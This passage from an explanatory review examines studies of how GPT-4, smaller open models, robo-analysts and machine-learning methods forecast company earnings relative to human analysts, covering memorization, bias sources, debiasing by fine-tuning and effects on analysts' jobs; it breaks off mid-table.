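Kim and colleagues stated in a later summary, *Large Language Models and the Future of Financial Analysis* (2024), that the result did not come from the model's memory. Anonymized financial statements make recall harder, but the sample went back to 1968, so most of the outcomes were in the years that GPT-4's training text covered. The model's accuracy also fell over time. According to Li and colleagues, it was 50.25% by 2020, about the same as a coin toss.

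Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4 Turbo to predict the direction of earnings, using press releases from 2022 to 2024. It was right 49.3% of the time, compared with 71.1% for analysts. Besides covering different dates, the two studies forecast over different horizons. Li and colleagues' 2024 draft asks about the next quarter, when analysts have plenty of recent information, while Kim and colleagues look further ahead. The contrast therefore does not prove that memory produced the 60.4%, but it does make the 7-point lead a poor guide to how well GPT-4 could predict new results.

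### GPT-4 against the consensus on EPS

Li and colleagues' main test scored the EPS forecasts directly. The December 2024 draft used 6,848 press releases from 1,000 randomly chosen companies, covering the four quarters before and the four quarters after GPT-4 Turbo's cutoff of 30 April 2023. They compared each forecast with the analyst consensus for the same quarter. Both sides forecast EPS under the official accounting rules. Analysts are usually less accurate on that figure than on the adjusted one they prefer, which made the benchmark easier to beat.

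GPT-4's average error was 4.8% of the share price and the analysts' was 3.2%. Very large errors at some companies inflate both averages. The median error was 0.8% for GPT-4 and 0.4% for the analysts, or 40 cents and 20 cents on a $50 share.

The design put GPT-4 at a disadvantage in two ways. The analyst consensus came from the first monthly snapshot after the announcement, so analysts could already have listened to the earnings call and spoken to managers. GPT-4 also received income statements for only the latest three quarters, which omitted the same quarter a year earlier. An analyst forecasting a retailer's Christmas quarter looks first at the previous Christmas, but GPT-4 didn't have that figure unless it was in the press release or its training data. A better prompt would probably have narrowed the gap, though nobody can tell from this test by how much.

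The October 2025 version, which adds Shen as an author, lengthens the forecast horizon from one quarter to one year. The gaps below are GPT-4's average error minus the analysts', as a percentage of the share price.

| | December 2024 draft | October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Press releases | 6,848 | 7,114 |
| Quantity forecast | Next-quarter EPS | One-year-ahead EPS |
| Gap before the cutoff | 1.7 | 3.3 |
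| Gap after the cutoff | 1.5 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's forecasts were less accurate than analysts' in both versions, before and after the cutoff. The gap was wider at the longer horizon, whereas the statistical models in earlier studies usually improved relative to analysts as the horizon lengthened. Those models had learned from past data how earnings tend to develop over a year or more.

The evidence on memory is weaker. In the 2024 draft, the gap was no larger after the cutoff than before it, which suggests that memory had helped the model little. The gap widened only in the fourth quarter after the cutoff, to 2.1%, and a single quarter could be unusual for other reasons. The 3.8% gap in the later version looks like clearer deterioration, but GPT-4 could not have remembered the year-ahead results for press releases issued less than a year before the cutoff, because companies announced those results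 after it. A wider gap after the cutoff may mean that the model's general knowledge of companies and the economy was going out of date.

Li and colleagues also examined what information the model used. Much like a human reader, it tended to pick sentences that came early in the press release and contained figures or company guidance. It also tended to pick long and negative sentences, and its forecasts were worse when it did. It chose net profit margin as a ratio in 79% of cases and return on equity in 56%, while analysts most often forecast operating profit. On average, 1.4 of its three measures matched the analysts' three. Forecasts were less accurate when fewer measures matched, but there was no such link after adjustment for company size and the number of analysts.

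All of this relies on the model's own account of what influenced its output. The study checked this account by asking GPT-4 to justify each choice, but that produces more text from the same source and can't establish what drove the number. The confidence scores were also a poor warning, since they were higher than usual in the fourth quarter after the cutoff, when the model was furthest behind.

### Thirteen smaller models and the consensus

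A larger test appeared in October 2026. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, used 45,964 quarterly reports that US companies filed between 2001 and 2024. They tested eight general-purpose models and five adapted to finance, with between 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the weights set by training). All were openly available, and none was a frontier model. Each model received a summary of analysts' forecasts, the company's rank among its peers on measures such as revenue growth and debt, and the section of the report in which managers discuss the quarter, typically about 6,500 words. It then forecast the next quarter's EPS.

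The strongest models came closer to the actual result than the median individual analyst on about 40–43% of events, and closer than the best analyst on about 22–25%. They did worse than the median analyst more often than not, even though that comparison favored them in three ways. The median individual is easier to beat than the consensus, the models had newer information because the analysts made their forecasts before the filing appeared, and most of the results were probably from the models' training years.

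Only 41% of the language-model forecasts fell between the lowest and highest analyst forecasts, while 35% were below every analyst's and 24% were above. On average they still looked much like the analysts' forecasts, mainly because the low and high ones offset each other. The typical one was slightly pessimistic, at the 43rd percentile of the analysts' forecasts.

### Why anchoring on the consensus hurt

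Wang and colleagues also tried a second prompt, using an approach they call consensus anchoring. They told the model to start from the analysts' mean forecast and return only an adjustment between minus $3 and plus $3, which should stay near zero unless the filing gave strong reasons. Because the first prompt also showed the consensus, the experiment compares models free to depart from it with models told to stay close to it, and does not test the effect of seeing the consensus.

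Anchoring made the forecasts more like the analysts', with 59.5% now falling within the analysts' range, but the mean absolute error rose. Suppose the consensus is $2.20, but the filing describes a failing product line and actual EPS is $1.40. A model without the anchor might forecast $1.70, an error of 30 cents. A model told to make small adjustments to the consensus might forecast $2.10, an error of 70 cents. Staying near the consensus adds large errors mainly when analysts are badly wrong.

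However, the reported increase in error, about $10.80 a share, is hard to believe. If the models kept to the $3 limit, the consensus must have missed the results by at least $7.80 a share more, on average, than the models' unrestricted forecasts did. Quarterly EPS is rarely that large. A few cases in which the forecast and the result were on different scales, as can happen after a share split, would explain the increase, because only a model free to depart from a consensus on the wrong scale could avoid the error.

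The share of analysts beaten is less sensitive to such cases. Anchored models beat the median analyst 1.2 percentage points more often, a difference that could be chance, and the best analyst 7.4 points less often. The lower rate against the best analyst is expected, because some analyst is closer than the consensus on most results, so a forecast that stays near the consensus will rarely be the closest. For the typical filing, then, anchoring probably made little difference to accuracy. Only the finance-adapted Llama-Fin-8B beat the median analyst more than half the time, at 52.5% with anchoring.

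Ham's best models also adjusted the consensus and beat analysts, but they had learned from past errors when to lower a forecast and by how much. The LLMs had one filing and an instruction to be cautious, so they had no way to identify which consensus forecasts needed correcting.

Small models may also give weight to the wrong parts of a document. Khaybullina (2026), in *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts*, wrote synthetic earnings announcements, so the models could not have memorized the outcomes, and changed one feature at a time. Five of six very small models responded more to the tone of uninformative commentary than to whether EPS beat the consensus. The test does not measure forecast accuracy, because synthetic announcements have no actual earnings to compare with the forecasts. It also covers only models under 8 billion parameters, so the results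 may not apply to the largest ones.

### Live tests of stronger models

A live test avoids the memory problem because the model makes its forecast before anyone knows the outcome. Koijen and Levy ran one that forecast share price reactions to earnings announcements instead of earnings. Three frontier models read earnings call transcripts in real time and predicted that day's share price reaction. The sample was 1,849 US announcements in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to LeCompte in *Explaining Earnings Announcement Stock Returns Using LLMs*.

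The measure of success was R², the share of the variation in price reactions that a prediction explains. The usual predictor, the gap between reported EPS and the consensus (the earnings surprise), explains only about 5% by itself, according to UChicago News' *How AI is starting to explain stock-price moves*, and the best earlier research reached about 8%. Adding an LLM's reading of the earnings call raised the figure to 11–16%, depending on the model. Summaries about 28 times shorter than the calls did almost as well.

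Koijen and Levy then tested two ways for the systems to learn from their mistakes. The first rewrote the prompt after each round of errors, and the new version included a warning that good results are usually "priced in" because investors already expect companies to grow and beat estimates. This cut the squared error by about 30% in training, but mostly by correcting the model's general over-optimism about good news, which does not help distinguish one company's reaction from another's. The second method built up a rulebook of lessons from past cases, such as how to treat a fast-growing company whose losses are not shrinking. It raised R² to between 17% and 19% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5.

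The best systems left more than four-fifths of the variation unexplained, but they explained more than twice as much as decades of research had. They did this by extracting information from the call that is missing from the EPS figure, including managers' guidance about future quarters. That information should also help forecast EPS, but the study did not test this. The models explained a price move at about the same time as the call, which is easier than predicting a result months away.

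### How quickly the results date

Neither EPS study can show whether the strongest models of late 2026 beat analysts, because those models are several generations newer than GPT-4 Turbo and much larger than the ones Wang and colleagues tested. Related evidence is thin. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that Intelligent Alpha, which has an LLM-driven fund, publishes its own benchmark of how well AI predicts corporate earnings, but the firm has a commercial interest in the result. In April 2026, researchers at JPMorganChase compared reports by four AI research agents with 100 professional reports written before earnings announcements. On a four-point quality scale, the professionals averaged 2.84 and the best agent, Google's Gemini, averaged 2.31, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*. Those scores measure the overall quality of the reports, not EPS accuracy.

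Old tests also cannot be reused on new models. The earnings results that GPT-4 Turbo could not have known in 2023 are now public, and they are probably in the training data of models trained since then. Rerunning Li and colleagues' test on a current model would bring back the hindsight they chose their dates to avoid. A new forecast of EPS one year ahead cannot be scored for about a year, and by then the provider may have replaced or withdrawn the model. Gao and colleagues used an openly downloadable model partly for this reason, since OpenAI had already retired the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT.

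Live tests take less time with quarterly forecasts, because more than 2,000 US companies report each quarter, enough to detect modest differences in accuracy within a few months. Koijen and Levy plan to update their results every earnings season. The trading firm Optiver is sponsoring a public competition based on their benchmark, in which entrants' systems respond to announcements as they happen, and more than 200 people had joined by July 2026. The competition scores predictions of share-price reactions, but the same system could also store an EPS forecast for the next quarter with that day's consensus, and compare both with the result three months later.

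## Did automation remove bias or move it?

Automated forecasts and ratings are on average much less optimistic than analysts', but they contain predictable errors. Random forests revise their two-year earnings forecasts too strongly. Large language models extrapolate recent trends, and ChatGPT forecast far higher earnings for Chinese companies than DeepSeek, a Chinese model, did. Some of these errors come from the data and some from the method, which affects how easy they are to fix.

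### Robo-analysts' ratings

Robo-analysts are research firms that use software to process company filings and produce buy, hold and sell recommendations. *Human Versus Machine* (Coleman, Merkley and Pacelli, 2022) compared their recommendations with those of traditional analysts. According to Business Insider, a draft of the study covered 76,568 reports issued by seven of these firms between 2003 and 2018. The study examined recommendations and share returns, not earnings forecasts.

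Coleman and colleagues define robo-analysts as programs that human analysts assist. New Constructs (2021), one of the firms in the sample, quotes a passage from the paper that describes set rules with limited human review. People also wrote those rules, so the study compares analysts who judge each company afresh with analysts who turned their judgment into a procedure and applied it to every company.

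Buys made up just over 30% of robo-analysts' ratings, compared with 47% of traditional analysts', according to Financial Advisor's *Robot Analysts Outwit Humans on Investment Picks, Study Shows*. For the same stock, a robo-analyst was 14% less likely than a traditional analyst to have a buy rating and 16% more likely to have a sell, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Man versus Machine*, the researchers' own summary of their draft. The 14% and 16% are probably percentage points, since 14 points would account for most of the gap between 47% and just over 30%.

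Robo-analysts were also less likely to recommend companies that might soon hire an investment bank, which fits the evidence that banking business makes analysts optimistic. They also recommended fewer glamour stocks, the fashionable shares that trade at high prices relative to profits. This difference is harder to interpret, because a rule that marks down expensive shares may correct analysts' enthusiasm but is also a bias itself, and it will be wrong in years when expensive shares do well.

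Robo-analysts also revised their ratings more often than traditional analysts, by about one revision per company per year. They were less likely to revise after an earnings announcement and more likely to revise after a periodic filing, the long quarterly or annual report that regulators require.

In the draft, shares that robo-analysts rated a buy earned abnormal returns of 6.4% to 6.9% a year, against 1.2% to 1.7% for traditional analysts' buys. The shares that robo-analysts rated a sell also went on to earn positive abnormal returns, so betting against them was not profitable. This is surprising because conflicted analysts hold back on sell ratings, so one might expect automation to help most there. The extra sell ratings offset a tendency towards buy ratings but did not identify the shares that would do badly. A balanced mix of ratings is weak evidence of good judgment, because a program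 that assigned ratings at random would also produce one.

Share prices hardly moved when robo-analysts published ratings. The draft found no significant short-run reaction, and the published paper reports a weak one. The researchers' possible explanations are that the ratings contain little information, that few investors know these firms, or that investors distrust algorithms. The later returns on the buy ratings are evidence against the first explanation. Those returns may even depend on the weak reaction, because if investors had acted on a buy rating at once, the price would have risen then and left less to earn afterwards.

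### Average optimism in earnings forecasts

Models fitted to past results also remove most of the average optimism in analysts' earnings forecasts. Frank and colleagues produced random forest forecasts of EPS without the look-ahead bias that overturned the 2023 study. They compared these forecasts with the analyst consensus over more than a million company-months at each horizon.

| Average excess of forecast over actual EPS | Analysts | Random forest |
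|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | 14.6 cents | 2.9 cents |
| Two years ahead | 36.4 cents | 0.1 cents |

The forest removed between half and four-fifths of the analysts' optimism at one year, depending on the sample. For their main tests, Frank and colleagues use one forecast per company per year, made soon after the annual results. In that sample, the forest's one-year forecasts were still 10 cents too high on average, compared with 21 cents for the analysts' forecasts.

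Average optimism is the easiest bias for a model to remove. Training lowers any forecast that was too high on past data, whether the analysts behind it were flattering managers or overconfident. But forecasts that are right on average can still be too high in recognisable circumstances, such as when they have just gone up.

### The revision test

The economists Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) gave their names to the usual test for errors of this kind. It regresses the forecast error on the latest forecast revision:

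actual − new forecast = a + γ × (new forecast − old forecast) + remainder.

Both forecasts are for the same year's earnings, but the old one was made a year earlier. The forecaster knows the revision when making the new forecast and could use any link between the revision and the error to improve that forecast, so γ should be zero. A positive γ means underreaction, because forecasts that rise should have risen further, and a negative γ means overreaction.

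If a forecast rises from $2.00 to $2.20, then, other things equal, actual earnings will on average be 2 cents above the new forecast when γ is 0.1 and 5 cents below it when γ is −0.25. Frank and colleagues ran the test on 99,963 company-years for the one-year forecasts and 58,864 for the two-year forecasts.

| Value of γ | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' consensus | 0.114 | −0.003 |
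| Ridge regression | 0.006 | −0.606 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.058 | −0.233 |
| Random forest | 0.044 | −0.237 |

At one year, the machines underreacted at most half as much as the analysts, and ridge regression barely underreacted at all. At two years, the analysts passed the test for over- and underreaction, while every machine overreacted strongly. The machines used the analysts' consensus as an input, but they can hardly have learned the two-year overreaction from it, since the analysts did not overreact at that horizon.

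The analysts' underreaction at one year does not have to come from bias in individual analysts. Each analyst learns some news that others miss and sensibly gives it limited weight, so the consensus moves too little even if every analyst is rational. Coibion and Gorodnichenko favoured a similar explanation for economists' forecasts. A single random forest's forecast is not an average across forecasters with different information, so the one-year comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference in judgment.

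A simpler test, which does not use revisions, also found no improvement. Companies that invest heavily tend to disappoint, and if forecasters allowed for this, investment would not predict their errors. For a company that invested an extra 10% of its assets, analysts' two-year forecasts were too high by a further 19 cents, and the machines' by 21 to 23 cents. But the machines' listed inputs did not include the investment rate, so adding it might remove much of this error.

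### How noise and shrinkage make a forecast fail

Economists usually attribute a failed revision test to psychology, such as anchoring on old beliefs or excitement about recent news. Frank and colleagues object that algorithms fail the test too, and they use a small model to argue that a sensible statistical method can fail it without any human weakness.

A company has an underlying earning power s, which persists from year to year:

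s(next year) = ρ × s(this year) + v,

where v is genuine news. The forecaster cannot observe s, only a signal z = s + η, where η is measurement noise, such as a one-off gain in the accounts. Next year's EPS equals next year's s plus something unforeseeable. The forecast is β × z, with

β = ρ × Vs / (Vs + Vn + λ).

Here Vs is the variance of earning power (the signal variance), Vn is the variance of the noise, and λ is the penalty that a method such as ridge regression applies to large weights. This shrinkage, called regularisation, makes a model less sensitive to chance patterns in its training data.

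A year earlier, the forecast of the same earnings was ρ × β × (last year's z). Subtracting it from the new forecast gives the revision:

revision = β × (v + η − ρ × last year's η).

The revision mixes news and noise, which have opposite effects on the error. One unit of news raises next year's earnings by ρ but the forecast by only β, so earnings come in above the forecast by ρ − β. One unit of noise raises the forecast by β and the earnings by nothing, so earnings come in below the forecast. The sign of γ depends on which effect is larger. If r is the persistence of the noise, the full result is

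γ = [(1 − ρ²)λ − ρ(ρ − r)Vn] / [(1 − ρ²)Vs + (1 + ρ² − 2ρr)Vn].

Suppose the persistence ρ is 0.9, the signal variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.5 and the noise does not persist (r = 0). The numerator is then 0.19λ − 0.405 and the denominator is 1.095. The last column below gives the forecast's MSE, excluding the unforeseeable part of EPS.

| Penalty λ | Weight β on the signal | γ | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
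| 0 | 0.60 | −0.37 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.36 | −0.20 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.20 | +0.15 | 0.70 |

A forecaster with no penalty overreacts, because much of each revision is a response to noise. A heavier penalty weakens the response to everything, and at a penalty of 3 the forecaster underreacts. At about 2.1 the two effects cancel and the forecast passes the test, but its MSE is about 0.65, considerably higher than that of the forecast that fails the test at −0.37.

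Frank and colleagues found something similar in real data when they changed only the penalties. In gradient boosting, the learning rate sets how much of each new tree's correction is added to the model, so a low rate means heavy shrinkage. As they raised the rate from 0.01 to 0.4, γ fell from 0.675 to −0.040. The forecasts were most accurate at 0.1, where γ was 0.058. At 0.3, they passed the test, but their MSE was 2.4% higher. For ridge regression, the penalty hardly affected γ, which rose only from 0.001 to 0.006 over the whole range.

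### Would a better forecaster pass?

The forecaster in the model uses only the latest signal. Someone who remembered earlier years could do better, because a single good year after ten mediocre ones is probably noise. The best method, the Kalman filter, keeps a running estimate of earning power and, with the numbers above, moves its prediction 42% of the way towards each new signal. Frank and colleagues describe their weight β (without the penalty) as the Kalman filter formula, but a Kalman filter also uses the earlier signals.

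The running estimate has an MSE of 0.36, against 0.46 for the best forecast from one signal. It also passes the revision test exactly, because its error is unrelated to anything the forecaster knew on the forecast date, including the revision. So in the example with no penalty, the overreaction of −0.37 comes entirely from ignoring the past.

This matters for the real machines because their inputs mostly described a single point in time: the last annual EPS, current financial ratios, the share price and the state of the economy. The consensus forecast adds some history indirectly. By contrast, de Silva and Thesmar gave their models three years of each company's accounts. Frank and colleagues could have checked their explanation directly by testing whether adding earlier years reduced the overreaction, but they did not.

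The penalty also has no benefit inside the model. The MSE in the table rises with every increase in λ because the forecaster already knows ρ and both variances. Shrinkage helps only when a model must estimate its weights from limited data, as real models do. It did help in the gradient boosting experiment, so part of the argument holds, and a forecaster with limited data can be right to accept a slight failure of the test. However, the failure at the best setting was small, about half the size of the analysts'.

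The large failures at two years are harder to defend. In the model, the two-year forecast is ρ times the one-year forecast. The revision and the predictable part of the error shrink by the same factor, so γ is identical at both horizons. To explain why the machines pass or nearly pass at one year and fail badly at two, Frank and colleagues have to assume that noise is greater at the longer horizon. They criticise behavioural theories for needing a similar adjustment. The formula also cannot produce a γ below −0.5, but ridge regression's was −0.606.

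The two-year machine forecasts were also less accurate than analysts' forecasts. Their MSE was 2.08 for the random forest, 2.09 for gradient boosting and 4.01 for ridge regression, against 1.99 for analysts. The overreaction therefore did not come with better accuracy.

Noise in the forecasts is a simpler explanation. de Silva and Thesmar show that noise that grows with the forecast horizon can turn γ from positive to negative, even if the forecaster responds to news in the same way at every horizon. Suppose an analyst includes 80% of each year's news in the forecast immediately and the rest a year later, and that the news has a variance of 400 squared cents. The delay gives the revision and the error a positive covariance of 0.8 × 0.2 × 400 = 64. Random noise in the new forecast raises the revision and lowers the error by the same amount, so it reduces the covariance by the variance of the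 noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 6 cents at one year, the covariance is 64 − 36 = 28, which looks like underreaction. If the standard deviation is 14 cents at two years, the covariance is 64 − 196 = −132, which looks like overreaction.

Machine forecasts can contain this kind of noise too. Frank and colleagues trained their two-year model on the previous 24 months of data and their three-year model on the previous 48. A two-year revision subtracts last year's three-year forecast from this year's two-year forecast, so it compares two separately trained models. Differences between the models may add random scatter to the revisions, although nobody has measured how much.

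Research-intensive and young companies should have noisier accounts, and γ was lower for them in both human and machine forecasts. For analysts' forecasts, γ was 0.049 among younger companies and 0.139 among older ones. For gradient boosting, the figures were 0.026 and 0.069. This supports a role for noise but does not show that shrinkage is responsible, because noise alone would produce the same pattern.

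### Analysts with technical training

If statistical methods cause overreaction, analysts who adopt them should start to overreact. Frank and colleagues used LinkedIn and records from the US regulator FINRA to look up the education of 858 analysts active in 2018. They counted 173 as technical, mostly people with degrees in subjects such as statistics, computer science or engineering. They compared one-year forecasts before and after 2013, by which time free machine learning software had become easy to use.

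| Value of γ | Before 2013 | After 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical analysts | 0.020 | −0.147 | −0.167 |
| Other analysts | 0.107 | −0.014 | −0.121 |

Technical analysts moved to clear overreaction after 2013, but the other analysts moved almost as far in the same direction. The changes differ by only 0.046, with a standard error of about 0.10 by a rough calculation from the published t-statistics that treats the four estimates as independent. Something seems to have changed for all analysts, and there is not enough evidence that technical training made the change larger.

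The size of the shift is also hard to explain by analysts copying the machines. Copying should have moved their results towards the machines' one-year results, which were between zero and 0.06, but technical analysts' results went well past that, to −0.147. Frank and colleagues suggest that analysts working by hand had always shrunk their forecasts heavily and that software led them to shrink less. However, they do not know which analysts used machine learning, and selecting people still working in 2018 leaves out those who had already left. Technical analysts also cover more technology companies and younger companies, whose signals are noisier, although the comparison controls for permanent differences between companies.

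### Language models and recent trends

LLMs have a different source of error, the human-written text they learn from. In news stories and analysts' commentary, for example, writers often expect a rising share to keep rising. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the American Economic Association's 2026 conference, tests whether OpenAI's GPT-4o does the same. The test covers forecasts of share returns, not earnings.

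One study used 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten shares by expected return over the coming week. GPT-4o received the last twelve weeks of returns for the same ten shares, without names or dates, and ranked the shares itself. Like the human contestants, it gave the most weight to the latest weeks. Actual returns tend to reverse over such short periods, so the shares it ranked highest did worse on average. The human and GPT-4o rankings had a correlation of only 0.28. People gave more weight to recent losses, and GPT-4o gave more to recent gains.

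The same tendency probably affects earnings forecasts. Chen and colleagues got very similar results when they relabelled the numbers as quarterly changes in cash flow, although they did not ask the model to forecast a real company's earnings.

GPT-4o was also too optimistic and too confident. Given ten years of a share's monthly returns, it forecast an average return of 2.0% for the next month, compared with an average of 1.38% in the data it received and an actual average of 1.12%. The ranges it gave should have contained the actual return 80% of the time but did so 69% of the time. Ranges from the 10th to the 90th percentile of past returns did better, at 78%. Most of GPT-4o's misses were large gains, with 19% of actual returns above its range instead of the expected 10%.

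The cause of this pattern is less certain. Market forecasts from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.74 and 0.67 with GPT-4o's. Similar training text could explain that, but so could the basic design, since every LLM learns by continuing sequences. Either way, averaging several such models would remove little of the error. Chen and colleagues also cite Bini and colleagues (2025), who found that LLMs' beliefs were more rational than their preferences and that behaviour varied across generations of models. The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may extrapolate less.

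### Repair by retraining

Asking a model to avoid the error helps only a little. Chen and colleagues' best prompt, which first had GPT-4o reflect on research about investors' expectations, cut the extrapolation by about 30%. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tried changing the model itself, using Qwen3-32B, an openly available Chinese model with 32 billion parameters.

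The first experiment was one that economists had already run on people. The model sees 40 values of an artificial series and forecasts the next two, over repeated rounds. Each series has a known persistence. At zero persistence, every value is an independent random draw around zero, so the best forecast is always zero. At one, the series is a random walk, and the best forecast is the latest value. The revision test, in which a negative γ indicates overreaction, gave a γ of −0.456 at zero persistence and −0.260 at one. Like people, the model overreacted most when the latest value was least useful for forecasting.

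At zero persistence, the original model's forecasts varied almost as much as the series, with a standard deviation of 18.9 against 20. Telling the model it was a sophisticated rational investor made no real difference. A prompt that defined extrapolation bias and warned against it shrank γ to −0.150 for the random walk, but only to −0.438 at zero persistence.

Gao and colleagues then trained the model on about 30,000 examples, each pairing a series with the best possible forecast. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Where a layer originally computes Wx, with W a large table of weights and x the input, the adapted layer computes Wx + BAx. Training changes only B and A, which are much smaller tables than W. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at first. The training run cost a few hundred dollars.

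On new series, γ was then between −0.073 and −0.003, and no value was significantly different from zero. But the retrained model still forecast poorly two steps ahead. At zero persistence, the best two-step forecast is also zero, but the model's averaged 6.0, with a standard deviation of 12.1. The revision test cannot detect this because, if the newest forecast is the best possible, its error is unrelated to the revision, however bad the older forecast was.

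The second experiment used real shares. The model received the last twelve monthly returns of companies in the S&P 500, without names or dates, and forecast the next month's return. Gao and colleagues retrained it on actual returns from 2001 to 2011 and tested it on 2016 to 2024.

| | Effect of a 1-point higher return last month | Average, per month | Change in actual return per 1-point higher forecast |
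|---|---|---|---|
| Actual returns | −0.05 | 1.1% | |
| Original model's forecasts | +0.39 | 1.1% | −0.07 |
| Retrained model's forecasts | −0.12 | 2.9% | +0.14 |

The original model predicted that last month's best-performing stocks would keep outperforming, and its forecasts were slightly negatively correlated with actual returns. After retraining, the correlation was positive, but the forecasts explained only about 0.1% of the variation in returns.

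Retraining also overshot, with the model forecasting a reversal of 12 cents on the dollar when actual returns reversed by 5 cents. The training years include the crash of 2008 and the rebound of 2009, which may have made the forecast reversal unusually strong. The average forecast rose from 1.1% a month, which matched actual returns, to 2.9%, or about 41% a year. Retraining did correct the extrapolation, as Gao and colleagues say, but it also made the forecasts much too optimistic overall. An investor choosing between shares and cash would have been better off with the original model's average.

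### ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Chinese companies

Errors can also come from what the training text leaves out. Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, had the American model ChatGPT 4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 forecast end-of-December 2024 EPS and share prices for 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Both models' training data ended about six months before that date, so neither could have memorized the results.

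ChatGPT's EPS forecasts were higher than DeepSeek's by 0.399 yuan a share on average, equal to 68% of the companies' average actual EPS. Its share price forecasts were higher by 2.4 yuan, or about 12.5% of the average price. Its average error was also 68% larger than DeepSeek's on EPS and 12% larger on prices. Human investors tend to favour companies in their own country, but ChatGPT, an American model, was more optimistic than DeepSeek about these foreign companies.

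Cao, Wang and Yi trace the gap to news coverage. Chinese media report on many of these companies that US media rarely mention. Compared with DeepSeek, ChatGPT was most optimistic about companies whose bad news had appeared mainly in Chinese, and it was more pessimistic when the news that appeared mainly in Chinese was good. English-language sources give better coverage to Chinese companies that also list shares in the United States, and the EPS gap for those companies was about 55% smaller.

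Adding summaries of two years of Chinese news to both models' prompts eliminated the gaps in EPS, price and tone. DeepSeek's answers barely changed, which suggests it already had the information. The summaries probably included many companies' reported profits, so ChatGPT may have lacked basic figures as well as bad news.

Other checks make a general difference in bias between the models unlikely. The models gave similar forecasts for invented companies with Chinese-sounding names and for real US companies. The gap remained when the researchers changed the language of the prompt.

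After ChatGPT's release, US-based analysts became slightly more optimistic about Chinese companies relative to analysts based in China, mainly where the news gap was widest. Cao, Wang and Yi do not claim that ChatGPT caused this. If it did, a gap in one model's training text has already affected published analyst forecasts, and comparing analysts with the model would not reveal the effect.

### Removed, inherited and created

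The table sorts these errors by origin, with the likely remedy for each.

| Predictable error | Origin | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lean towards buy ratings and banking clients | Largely removed by fixed rules | None needed while people with conflicts don't write or override the rules |
| Average optimism about EPS | Mostly removed by training on actual results | Regular retraining |
| LLMs' extrapolation of recent returns | Probably inherited from training text | Retraining, followed by fresh tests for overshooting |
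| ChatGPT's errors on Chinese companies | Inherited from gaps in training text | Local news in the prompt |
| Machines' overreaction at two years | Created by the method | Earlier years' accounts as inputs, and more stable models |
| Optimism of the retrained Qwen model | Created by the repair | A check on average forecasts as well as on extrapolation |

The groups can overlap. A combined forecast uses analysts' forecasts as an input, so it can inherit any of their errors that its training fails to correct. Cao, Jiang and colleagues showed in earlier work that a model can predict and subtract much of the error in analysts' target prices, but that correction requires years of data on past errors. An investor who asks an LLM about an unfamiliar foreign company has no such data and cannot tell in advance whether the missing news was good or bad.

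The two-year overreaction is the least certain finding. It appears in all three methods and persisted when Frank and colleagues left out the financial ratios, so it is unlikely to depend on them. But all the forecasts came from models given little of each company's history, and no one has repeated the test with several years of accounts. The error may therefore come from that design rather than from machine forecasting in general.

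## What happened to analysts' work and jobs?

Analysts' work changed before the number of analysts clearly did. In the 2010s, cheap new data led them to focus on the next few quarters, and those who covered widely discussed companies became more likely to drop them or to leave the profession. Generative AI has since helped analysts produce fuller reports, but one large study found that overloaded analysts became less accurate relative to their peers. In 2026 some banks cut jobs and cited AI. No published study isolates the effect of AI on how many analysts brokers employ.

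### Cheap data and distant earnings

Social media posts, satellite images and other alternative data mostly describe what is happening at a company now. They can help forecast next quarter's EPS but contain little about profits three years away. *Does Alternative Data Improve Financial Forecasting?*, by Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard, uses a theoretical model to show that such data can make long-term forecasts worse. The data make it easier to learn about the short term, so a forecaster with limited attention may sensibly focus more on the short term and less on later years.

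A simple invented example, much cruder than their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose an analyst has 40 hours to spend on a company, and knowledge of each horizon grows with the square root of the hours spent on it. The analyst chooses s short-term hours and l long-term hours to maximize

k × √s + √l, with s + l = 40,

where k is the quality of the short-term data. The best split is s/l = k².

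| | Old data (k = 1) | Better short-term data (k = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on the short term | 20 | 27.7 |
| Hours on the long term | 20 | 12.3 |
| Short-term knowledge | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| Long-term knowledge | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The analyst knows more in total than before but 22% less about the long term. An analyst who wanted only the old level of short-term knowledge could instead reach it in 9 hours and spend the other 31 on the long term. Theory alone does not show which choice analysts will make.

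Dessaint and colleagues therefore measured how closely analysts' forecasts tracked actual results at different horizons. They looked at changes over the long run and at differences in analysts' exposure to social media data. In both tests, short-term forecasts came to track results more closely and long-term forecasts less closely, as predicted.

Alternative data improved analysts' short-term earnings forecasts, which were already more accurate than the models', and worsened their long-term forecasts, which were already less accurate. This helps funds that trade on quarterly results, but funds that value companies on distant profits get poorer forecasts.

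### Competition from automated ratings

Some analysts also faced software that rated the same shares they did. Grennan and Michaely (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and High-Skilled Work*, studied how analysts responded between 2010 and 2016. They used data from TipRanks, a website whose "Smart Score" predicts whether a share will outperform. They measured AI competition by the number of social media posts about each company that the website's software had to process, and classed the top quarter of shares as "high AI". The average analyst covered 8.5 companies, two of them in that group.

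Companies that attract many posts differ from others in ways that may also affect analysts. Grennan and Michaely therefore used a method called instrumental variables and estimated the effect of posts using only the variation predicted by headline length in *USA Today*. Short headlines attract more clicks and more posts. The method also requires that headline length have no other link to analysts' decisions. Advertising determines how much space an editor has, and they found no link between headline length and earnings surprises or other important company news.

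The table gives the effect of a typical (one standard deviation) rise in AI competition, measured for departures as 2.4 more high-AI companies in the analyst's portfolio and for coverage as more posts about the company.

| Analyst's decision | Usual rate per quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the profession | 3.9% | +0.6 points |
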